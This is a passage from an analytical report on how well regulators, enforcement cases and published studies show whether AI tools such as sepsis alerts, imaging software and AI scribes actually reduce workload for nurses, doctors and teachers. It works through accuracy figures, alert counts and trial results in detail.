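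The tiers also have limited force. Districts need evidence from one of the top three tiers when they spend certain federal school-improvement money. For many other federal programmes the fourth tier is enough, and a vendor can often meet it with a diagram of how the product should work and a plan to study it. A district spending its own money does not have to meet any of the tiers.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) comes closer to requiring evidence about outcomes for workers. NICE advises the health service on which treatments and technologies are worth paying for, and in 2022 it extended its evidence standards for digital health products to cover AI. In one standard, it asks companies for real-world evidence that "the claimed benefits can be realised in practice". A company that claims its product frees up nurses' time should therefore measure nurses'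 time.

This rule is unusually good because it ties the evidence to the company's claims, but the company decides what to claim. A vendor that advertises faster diagnosis and doesn't mention workload has no reason under this standard to measure workload. The framework is also guidance for companies and buyers rather than law, and products meant only to save money or staff time fall into its lowest tier, where fewer standards apply.

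The NHS's purchasing checklist, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, covers clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems, and usability. The usability section is at best a proxy for worker outcomes, because a product that is easy to use can still create work. NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, published in April 2025, treats products that summarise a consultation as likely medical devices, unlike the usual American practice. This classification adds safety paperwork, but a supplier can complete it without showing that doctors finish work earlier.

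In January 2025, the Department for Education published *Generative AI: product safety expectations*, which sets standards for generative AI products used in English schools. The standards cover areas such as filtering harmful content, monitoring pupils' use, privacy, security and testing. The department also promotes generative AI as a way to reduce teachers' workload, but a product can meet the 2025 standards without any evidence that it reduces workload.

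### Action against vendors' claims

A company that advertises a benefit it can't support may also be breaking consumer-protection law, even if no regulator had to approve the product. Three American cases involve AI sold to hospitals or schools, or the kind of AI that teachers use. None was based on a promise that workers' jobs would improve.

The first concerned Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company in September 2024 and said that at least four major hospitals in the state were giving it patient data in real time. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement in the software's output. The investigators concluded that the company's accuracy figures were "likely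 inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

Even if a company finds no severe errors, it must check nearly 300,000 randomly chosen outputs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. At two minutes per output, the checking would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work for one person.

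The meaning of the figure also depends on what the company counts. A hospital that produces 500 summaries a day, each containing 50 statements, should expect a severe error every 200 days if the rate is one per 100,000 summaries, but every four days if it is one per 100,000 statements. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same limit written as a percentage, though a hospital could easily mistake it for a second, independent reassurance.

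According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires Pieces either to explain clearly what its measures mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company must also give customers documentation on the risks of inaccurate output and how to monitor for it. These terms should help hospitals decide how much checking to do, but they don't require anyone to measure how long it takes.

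In advertising quoted by Kelley Drye, Pieces also offered to write clinical notes for hospital staff "so they don't have to". The case apparently did not consider whether the product spared doctors and nurses this work. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that its hallucination rate "was the sole focus" of the agreement. The company denied wrongdoing and maintained that the rate was accurate. It paid no financial settlement, and the agreement lasts five years but could end earlier.

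The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought the other two cases. Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that the company had misdescribed what the tool was trained on, and Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising* explains that the model was trained mainly on academic writing. Its accuracy fell to about 53% on other kinds of text. The final order, approved in August 2025, bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

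The FTC's complaint concerned misled customers. A detector that poor would also have created extra work for teachers who relied on it, since each false alarm can lead to a meeting with a pupil who did nothing wrong. The FTC did not need to measure that extra work to show that the accuracy claim was unsupported.

Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools. According to FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv made false or unsubstantiated claims that the scanners could detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and do both better than metal detectors. The FTC negotiated an order that bars unsupported claims about detecting weapons and lets some schools cancel their contracts, which usually ran for several years.

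GRC Report's *FTC Cracks Down on Evolv Technologies Over Misleading AI Security Claims* lists lower labour costs among the benefits Evolv advertised. This promised employers that they would pay for less work, which is unlikely to benefit security guards. The saving was also doubtful, because somebody has to deal with each false alarm, and PYMNTS reports that false alarms reached 50% after officials at one school made the scanner more sensitive. Evolv later introduced a setting to detect more knives and acknowledged that it might require more staff.

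Enforcers probably concentrate on accuracy claims because these contain numbers that a test can contradict. A claim like "So they don't have to" is much harder to disprove. A vendor that promises to save each nurse 40 minutes a shift has also made a factual claim, and there is no obvious reason why the standard of evidence applied to Workado couldn't apply to it. In practice, though, it would be harder to test. An investigator can run a text detector on sample documents in an afternoon, but checking the 40 minutes would require a study of nurses at work.

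Buyers may follow regulators in deciding what to ask about AI tools. Kelley Drye suggests that companies could use the terms of the Pieces settlement as questions to ask before they buy generative AI. A hospital that followed this advice would learn about accuracy, risks, training data and possible misuse, but it would have to ask separately whether the tool helps nurses finish work earlier.

### Who pays for the evidence

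Vendors and inventors produce much of the evidence that buyers see. Adaptive tutoring systems are the most heavily studied AI products in education, and Holmes writes that academics working at small scale, or developers doing marketing, carried out almost all the research on them. Many academic researchers study tools they have built themselves, so they are not necessarily disinterested either.

The effect of developer involvement on study results is fairly well established for other products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) found that drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer reported favourable efficacy results about 27% more often than other studies. In education, *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf and colleagues, 2020) compared studies in a US government database and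 found substantially larger average effects in those that developers carried out or commissioned. This did not seem to be simply because the developers had better programmes.

Neither review covered workplace AI or worker outcomes, so the size of any such bias in studies of nurses' workload, for example, is unknown. The same mechanisms should still apply, and they don't require anyone to falsify data. Suppose a vendor runs ten pilots of a tool that has no effect on staff and measures four outcomes in each. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. If the 40 comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is about 64%. The vendor can then publish an accurate account of the hospital pilot that showed a benefit and leave out the other nine.

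Sponsors can also influence the result by choosing what to measure. A company whose product shortens one task has good reason to time that task but little reason to record when people go home. Its study might be accurate and still mislead a buyer who cares about how long staff work. Sponsors are also likely to choose their most enthusiastic customers as study sites, where staff may have better training and support than those at an ordinary hospital.

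Buyers should at least be able to find out about these arrangements. The Pieces settlement requires the company to disclose any financial arrangement with people who endorse its products. But disclosure doesn't correct a biased study, and refusing all vendor money would leave many products without any trial. Advance registration offers better protection, because researchers publicly commit to particular outcomes before seeing any data. Grimon and Mills' Colorado trial was registered in advance and had outside funding, which makes it more trustworthy, despite its ties to the tool's developers, than many studies by people with no connection to the product.

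## Accuracy claims and their effect on clinicians' work

Researchers and regulators pay more attention to accuracy than to any other property of clinical AI. When a system warns staff about patients, its accuracy affects their workload because somebody has to check each warning. But the accuracy figure developers usually advertise is little help in predicting how many warnings a ward will get, or how many will be false.

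### How accuracy turns into alerts

Many hospitals use software to watch for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The software gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Four measures describe its accuracy:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the software flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it doesn't flag.
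- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Developers tend to advertise the AUROC. It summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so a hospital can't use it to calculate how many alerts its staff will get. That requires the sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold, and the share of patients who have sepsis, p. For 1,000 patients:

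true alerts = 1,000 × p × sensitivity

false alerts = 1,000 × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose two hospitals each screen 1,000 patients with sepsis software that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At the first, where one patient in ten has sepsis, staff get 90 true alerts and 90 false ones. At the second, where one in a hundred has it, staff get 9 true alerts and 99 false ones, so 11 out of 12 alerts are wrong even though the software is equally good in both hospitals.

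### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer on data from a place where the model was not built. They found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the sensitivity was 33%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the specificity was 83%.

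About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of these patients and missed 44. It would also have flagged 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis. Staff would therefore have had to check 181 patients to find 22 cases, or about eight patients per case.

Staff would have learned even less from the alerts than this suggests, because they were already treating most of the 22. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged during the study, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have speeded up. Over the ten and a half months of the study, that is about 22 flagged patients a day and four potentially useful alerts a week. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that staff gave timely antibiotics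 to 60% of the septic patients the model missed.

Epic cited the same 183 patients in the model's defence. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the model would probably have identified them in real time when staff might have missed them. Finding four extra patients a week could well justify the checking, if staff still take the alerts seriously after so many false ones.

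Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said that a higher threshold would have suited ward nurses and doctors better, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. This is a reasonable point about the number of false alerts, but a higher threshold would have made the model miss more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUROC.

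A better explanation is that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by "predicting" sepsis in patients whom a doctor already suspected of having an infection. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. But the definition credited the model for alerts from which a nurse would have learned nothing new.

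Other hospitals got similar results with the first version. Patel and colleagues combined three studies and estimated an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. They also compared Epic's figures for some of its other models with results from outside tests. The Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, scored 0.79 in outside tests, close to Epic's figure of 0.80. The end-of-life model scored 0.76, well below Epic's figure of 0.89. Epic told TechTarget that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*).

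### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems that had all made this adjustment. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so its claim for this model was about right.

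The older results still matter because, by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were using the old version, while 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

The table shows the alert calculation for both versions, per 1,000 stays or visits. For the new version, it uses the threshold at which the model catches 60% of cases, which Wong and colleagues chose so they could compare hospitals.

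| Hospital and version | AUROC | Sepsis cases | Cases flagged | False alerts | Patients checked per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 | 0.63 | 66 | 22 | 159 | 8 |
| Michigan, version 2 | 0.82 | 41 | 25 | 163 | 8 |
| Oregon, version 2 | 0.85 | 64 | 38 | 112 | 4 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland), version 2 | 0.92 | 18 | 11 | 39 | 5 |

At Michigan, the AUROC rose a great deal while the number of patients to check barely changed. All the extra accuracy went into catching a larger share of the cases. The two Michigan rows aren't strictly comparable, because the studies defined sepsis differently and the later one included patients seen only in the emergency department. Even so, a hospital with a better model can choose to catch more cases, have fewer false alerts, or do some of both. Staff notice less work only if the hospital uses some of the improvement to reduce alerts.

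Wong and colleagues also compared the two versions on the same patients, with both set to catch 60% of cases. With the old version, staff would have had to check about 7 to 14 patients per case found. The new version would have cut this to about 4 to 8, though most alerts would still have been false.

MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four health systems, but a larger share of its alerts were false than in Oregon. Sepsis was much rarer among its patients, as in the hypothetical example above.

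The 60% figure is also somewhat inflated. The new model can't reliably score patients in their first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If the model had missed all of those cases, it would have caught only about 42% of the total.

### Counting patients and counting alerts

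These calculations count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. A patient who stays for four days gets 384 scores, any of which could trigger an alert. Wong and colleagues therefore also counted each high score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By this count, staff would have had to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each true one.

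Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar difference at three Boston-area hospitals. They tested the new version without local adjustment on 31,951 hospital stays. The model ran silently, so its scores could not influence what staff did. It produced 6 false alerts for every true one and had an AUROC of 0.86 when results were counted by patient, but 24 false alerts for every true one and an AUROC of 0.62 when they were counted by prediction.

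Tuttle and colleagues think the usual method of counting results by patient makes models look better than they are. For a patient with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alerts earlier in the stay, even though a nurse on the ward gets those too. For other patients, it uses the highest score in the whole stay, but their median stay is under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis, which leaves little time for a false alert.

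Muting the software for a while after each alert can reduce the number of alerts nurses receive, but it can also suppress correct warnings of sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend muting, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often triggered a false alert early on, which then silenced the correct one. The effect may be smaller with a locally adjusted model.

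### What the alerts do to staff and patients

The staff time an alert takes depends on how the hospital expects staff to respond. In the children's emergency departments described in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), an alert interrupts the nurse and prompts clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle". If a hospital had the 181 alerts per 1,000 stays calculated for Michigan and nurses spent five minutes on each, they would spend about 15 hours in total, 13 of them on patients without sepsis. If each alert instead brought three people together for ten minutes, the total would be about 90 hours of staff time.

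Few studies have measured this burden. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review of such systems, found that researchers did not consistently consider who receives the alerts or whether the number is manageable. One study that measured staff workload appears in Gong, Bang and Lee's *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026). After a children's emergency department introduced an AI sepsis alert, the average task load of 40 clinicians and nurses rose from 43 to 57 on a standard questionnaire. The study had no comparison group, so a busier season could account for some of the rise.

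Other decision-support tools have reduced task load. In a simulation that Gong and colleagues also reviewed, paediatricians using a tool called PedsGuide rated the mental demand of their work about half as high as they did without it, possibly because doctors consult a guide when they want help, whereas an alert interrupts their work. According to *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, some professionals distrusted alert systems because of frequent false alarms, but they valued a prediction when the patient's condition was unclear or when the alert came with a specific action to take.

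The evidence on patients is more encouraging. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* covers a health system that switched on Epic's alerts in August 2024. Over the next four months, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% the researchers expected without the alerts. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected (43.5% against 47.0%), which suggests that staff weren't just treating everyone the model flagged. But a fall of a third in inpatient deaths is surprisingly large for one alert, so something else probably changed as well. The study measured patients' outcomes and antibiotic use, so it can't show what burden the alerts placed on staff.

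Benefits to patients may sometimes come directly from extra work for clinicians. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected Epic's Deterioration Index to its rapid response teams, so that a high score triggered an automatic call to the team. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that deaths fell by 18%. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises what appears to be the same study and adds that the teams had more call-outs. A hospital might reasonably accept more call-outs in exchange for fewer deaths, but it would need enough staff on the teams to answer them.

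### Watson for Oncology

Accuracy can also mean agreement with experts. In 2017, IBM publicised how often the cancer treatments recommended by its Watson for Oncology system matched those chosen by a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on patients' treatment together. Agreement was as high as 96% for lung cancer. Lobentanzer contrasts this with a Korean study of colon cancer that found strict agreement in 48.9% of cases.

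The definition of agreement explains some of this 47-point gap. When the Korean researchers also accepted treatments that Watson marked "for consideration" rather than recommended, agreement rose to 65.8%, which closes at most 17 points of the gap. The other 30 points have several possible causes, and their effects can't be separated using these two figures. The cancers, hospitals and patients were different. Agreement was only about 20% for Korean patients aged 70 or over, and local treatment guidelines and reimbursement rules also contributed to the gap. The Korean result is good evidence that a hospital shouldn't expect 96% agreement for its own patients, but it doesn't show that IBM's lung cancer figure was wrong.

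Neither figure shows whether Watson saved oncologists any work. If the board still discusses every patient, a system that always agrees with it only adds a step. To save time, the hospital would have to treat some patients without a board discussion, and it would then need to know which of Watson's recommendations it could trust.

### Medical imaging

AI for reading scans has produced one of the clearest reductions in workload. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and a second radiologist read only the high-risk ones. This cut the number of screen readings by about 44%, and radiologists found more cancers.

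The number of readings is only an indirect measure of radiologists' working day. The trial did not establish whether they went home earlier or felt less tired, and the remaining readings might take longer if radiologists have to consider the software's marks. The reduction also came from removing second readings. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there would usually be no second reading to remove.

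Other imaging studies have found smaller time savings, or none. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) describes a review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time reported a saving, but when the reviewers pooled the 12 similar enough, they found no significant effect. More than half of the 48 had a declared or potential conflict of interest. Gong and colleagues list a 2024 German study in which radiologists took 23.1 minutes to read a prostate scan with AI and 15.7 minutes without it. Their task load did not change significantly.

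Parikh and Lexa suggest that an inaccurate system slows radiologists down by giving them more to write as well as more to check. Some departments store the AI's findings permanently with the scan, and radiologists may fear that a court will blame them for missing something the AI had marked. Some therefore add a note to their report explaining why they disagree with a false alarm.

The largest survey on AI and radiologists' burnout, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), covered 6,726 radiologists at 1,143 hospitals in China between May and October 2023. Among those who used AI regularly or consistently, 42.9% met the criteria for burnout, compared with 37.3% of the others. The AI users also worked longer hours (a median of 45 a week, against 40) and read more images (131 a day, against 100).

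Liu and colleagues weighted the answers to make the two groups more alike, which narrowed the gap in burnout to 40.9% of AI users against 38.6% of non-users. In their main analysis, AI users had 20% higher odds of burnout (95% confidence interval 10% to 30%), and the odds were highest among those who used AI most. But even after weighting, AI users worked two more hours a week and read eight more images a day. The analysis adjusted for workload using a score from 0 to 5, which is probably too coarse to account fully for these differences.

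The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether AI wore radiologists out or hospitals bought it for departments that were already overworked. Heavier use was linked to more burnout, but this may be because the busiest radiologists also use AI the most.

By contrast, in a second Chinese survey that Parikh and Lexa also discuss, radiologists at 68 public hospitals had less burnout if they had used AI for longer. This could mean that AI becomes helpful once people are used to it, or that the radiologists who disliked it had stopped using it. The two surveys do not establish whether AI raises or lowers burnout.

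### What a buyer can work out from accuracy

To roughly forecast workload from accuracy figures, a hospital needs the model's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it plans to use, measured on its own patients. The safest way to get these figures is to run the model silently for a few months, as the Boston hospitals did. The silent run also shows how many alerts each ward would get per shift, including repeats, before any nurse has to deal with one.

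The hospital also has to subtract the work the new system replaces. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic says its sepsis model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS, a common checklist of warning signs such as fever and a fast heart rate. UCHealth in Colorado reported 19% fewer alerts than with another older scoring method. The first figure is the vendor's own, but the comparison is sensible because even a model whose alerts are mostly false can help a nurse if the old alarm was worse and the hospital switches it off. If the hospital keeps both, the new model can only add alerts, however accurate it is.

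A silent test can't measure how long nurses spend on each alert, how often an alert interrupts them at a bad moment, or whether they start ignoring alerts after a few weeks. To find out, the hospital has to switch the alerts on and study the nurses who receive them.

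## AI scribes: advertised and measured time savings

Hospitals buy AI scribes mainly to help staff, unlike sepsis alerts, which they buy mainly to help patients. Vendors advertise how many minutes a scribe will save a clinician, and researchers can test that claim by timing clinicians with and without the product. Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of clinicians' workload, 13 of which tested scribes.

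### From the recording to the signed note

Clinicians use most scribes in much the same way. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine at six American health systems that used a scribe called Abridge. The clinician chose the visit from the day's schedule, asked the patient for permission and recorded the conversation. The software then drafted a note in the usual format for an office visit. The clinician could highlight a passage to read the transcript or hear the recording behind it, and made any corrections before the note went into the patient's record.

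At Stanford, doctors record visits with a phone app connected to Epic's record system. According to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot, sorts the draft into four parts: history of the illness, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. The note also includes a statement that the clinician has told the patient about the recording and reviewed the text. Reviewing the draft is new work for clinicians. They also take on legal responsibility for a draft they didn't write, according to *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments.

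Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine Ontario family doctors in a mock clinic, with researchers playing the patients. Without a scribe, the average visit took 923 seconds, measured until the doctor saved the note. Doctors spent 194 of those seconds typing during the conversation and 155 finishing the note afterwards. With a scribe, no doctor typed during the conversation, but finishing the note took 209 seconds, probably because doctors had to read and correct the draft.

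Murray and colleagues report that AI scribes cut documentation time by 69.1%. This figure covers typing, handwriting and pasting, but not the time doctors spent waiting for the draft and reading it. The whole visit was only 62 seconds shorter with a scribe, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every doctor saw the same four patients in the same order and used the scribe for the second and fourth, so the visits with and without it involved different patients.

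In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), trained observers timed nine clinicians at a Singapore hospital across 169 consultations, some with the hospital's own scribe and some without. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe and 5.3 without it, a reduction of 15%. Clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the consultation with the scribe and 70% without it. But the total time per patient, including preparation and paperwork, hardly changed, at 13.2 minutes with the scribe and 13.7 without it.

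### What the vendors advertise

When Microsoft (2025) announced Dragon Copilot, which now includes DAX, it said that clinicians reported saving five minutes per encounter, that 70% reported less burnout and fatigue, and that 62% said they were less likely to leave their employer. On its *DAX Copilot* page, Microsoft attributes the five-minute figure to a July 2024 survey of 879 clinicians who were using the product. The figure is therefore an average of users' own estimates, and it excludes anyone who tried the scribe and stopped using it.

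Microsoft has since published a slightly lower figure for one customer, Cooper University Health Care in New Jersey. *Cooper University Healthcare adopts Microsoft ambient AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a saving of 4.15 minutes per patient, based on a survey of 30 users in autumn 2025.

Epic, which sells its own scribe, advertises results from its customers. According to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*, clinicians at John Muir Health saved 34 minutes a day on notes, and turnover among its doctors fell by 44%. Epic also reports that clinicians at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center cut evening record-keeping, or "pajama time", by nearly two hours a day. The page gives no method for these figures.

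Turnover is itself a worker outcome, and vendors seldom advertise one so concrete. But the 44% fall means little without the number of doctors it is based on. If 18 doctors left a group of 200 one year and 10 left the next, turnover would have fallen by 44%, and a change that size can easily happen by chance. Pay, management and the local job market also affect how many doctors leave.

### The UCLA trial

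The randomised trial that Lobentanzer set against Microsoft's claim involved 238 doctors from 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned the doctors to DAX, Nabla or their usual way of writing notes. They balanced the groups on time spent on notes, burnout and clinic days per week. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Nabla used language models such as GPT-4 at the time, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, so the results apply to an older generation of scribe.

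In the activity logs, time spent in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and did not change significantly with DAX. The preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, also compares the two products directly and reports that Nabla users' time fell by 7.8% relative to DAX users', with an interval that only just excludes zero.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a fall of 41 seconds. The control group, which had no scribe, also got faster, going from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. The net saving was therefore 23 seconds per note, or about six minutes a day for a doctor who writes 16 notes. Without a control group, the saving would have appeared to be the full 41 seconds. For DAX, eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI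 questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the net saving at 5 seconds.

Before they had an AI scribe, doctors at UCLA spent less than four and a half minutes on the average note, so the scribe could not have saved them five minutes of note-writing per visit. The rest of the five minutes would have to come from other parts of the visit, though a scribe's main job is writing the note.

Low use partly explains why the effect was small. Doctors used DAX in 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%. The intention-to-treat results include visits in which doctors didn't use their assigned scribe, so the saving in visits with Nabla was probably larger than 23 seconds.

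The doctors also filled in questionnaires about strain, including the Mini-Z, which covers burnout, stress and working conditions. The table shows how each scribe group differed from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Questionnaire | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
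| Mini-Z (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |

DAX saved almost no measurable time, but its users reported at least as much relief as Nabla's. Lukac and colleagues treat these results as provisional because strain was a secondary outcome and the trial ran at one institution. The doctors also knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers.

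Doctors' average rating of how often the drafts contained clinically significant inaccuracies was close to "occasionally" for both products. UCLA Health says the most common problems were omissions and wrong pronouns. Omissions are harder to spot than wrong words because the doctor has to remember what the patient said to notice it's missing. Doctors reported one mild safety incident.

### The Wisconsin trial

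A second trial, at the University of Wisconsin's health system, had wellbeing as its main outcome (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). The 66 participants were 48 doctors and 18 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The trial randomly assigned them to three groups of about 22 that started using Abridge six weeks apart, and compared those who had started with those still waiting. The university's hospital and a federal grant paid for the trial, and Abridge did not contribute.

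Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for exhaustion and detachment fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment, which includes finding the work meaningful, rose by 0.14 points (interval 0.004 to 0.28).

The researchers did not count the fulfilment result as significant, even though its interval excludes zero. The trial had two main outcomes, so they had split the usual 5% allowance for false positives equally, requiring a P value below 0.025 for each. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that covers the trial, gives a P value of 0.04 for fulfilment.

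Participants spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (95% confidence interval 10 to 33 minutes), and this result held when the researchers removed the most extreme observations. After-hours work appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but when they removed the highest 3% of observations, the estimated reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

UW Health announced in a press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, that the scribe had cut documentation by 30 minutes a day, almost 40% more than the trial's estimate of the time saved on notes. UW Health may have used the less reliable figure for after-hours work.

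The saving was larger in Wisconsin than at UCLA, probably in large part because clinicians used the scribe more often. The Wisconsin trial had a median use rate of 71%, more than twice the rate at UCLA. It accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe, completed the training and saw at least 20 patients a week, so its results are better evidence of what a scribe can do for motivated clinicians than of what happens when a hospital gives one to everybody.

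### Five health systems

The largest controlled study so far is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026). They collected activity logs from 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. The health systems used DAX, Abridge or Ambience. Because most adopters had volunteered, the researchers used difference-in-differences to compare them with clinicians without a scribe.

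For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3), a cut of about 10%. Their total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3%. The table shows how the results varied between groups.

| Group | Documentation (minutes per 8 scheduled hours) | After-hours work (minutes per 8 scheduled hours) | Visits per week |
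|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | −16.0 | −3.1 (not significant) | +0.49 |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | −27.3 | −5.5 (not significant) | +1.02 |
| Lower or unknown use | −9.8 | −1.9 (not significant) | +0.20 (not significant) |
| Senior doctors | −13.3 | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −27.6 | −19.7 | +1.94 |

Less after-hours work would be the most obvious benefit to clinicians at home, but the average amount barely changed. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.8 minutes to a rise of 0.5 minutes. There may be a small reduction, since some of the researchers' alternative analyses found a statistically significant one. But the interval rules out an average saving across these five systems anywhere near the two hours a day that Epic advertises for Pittsburgh.

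Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved much more time, about 20 minutes of after-hours work. Results from Jefferson Health also suggest that they benefit most. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that they got back 2.5 times as much time per day as doctors. After-hours work at Jefferson fell by up to 16.6%, which is the best result rather than the average.

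Heavy users saved nearly three times as much documentation time as other users. Only about 32% of adopters were known to use their scribe in at least half of visits. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, Rotenstein says the difference shows the value of helping clinicians become comfortable with the technology. That may be right, but it could also be that clinicians whose visits suit a scribe save more time with it and so use it more. In that case, persuading a reluctant surgeon to use it in every visit would save less than the 27 minutes that heavy users saved.

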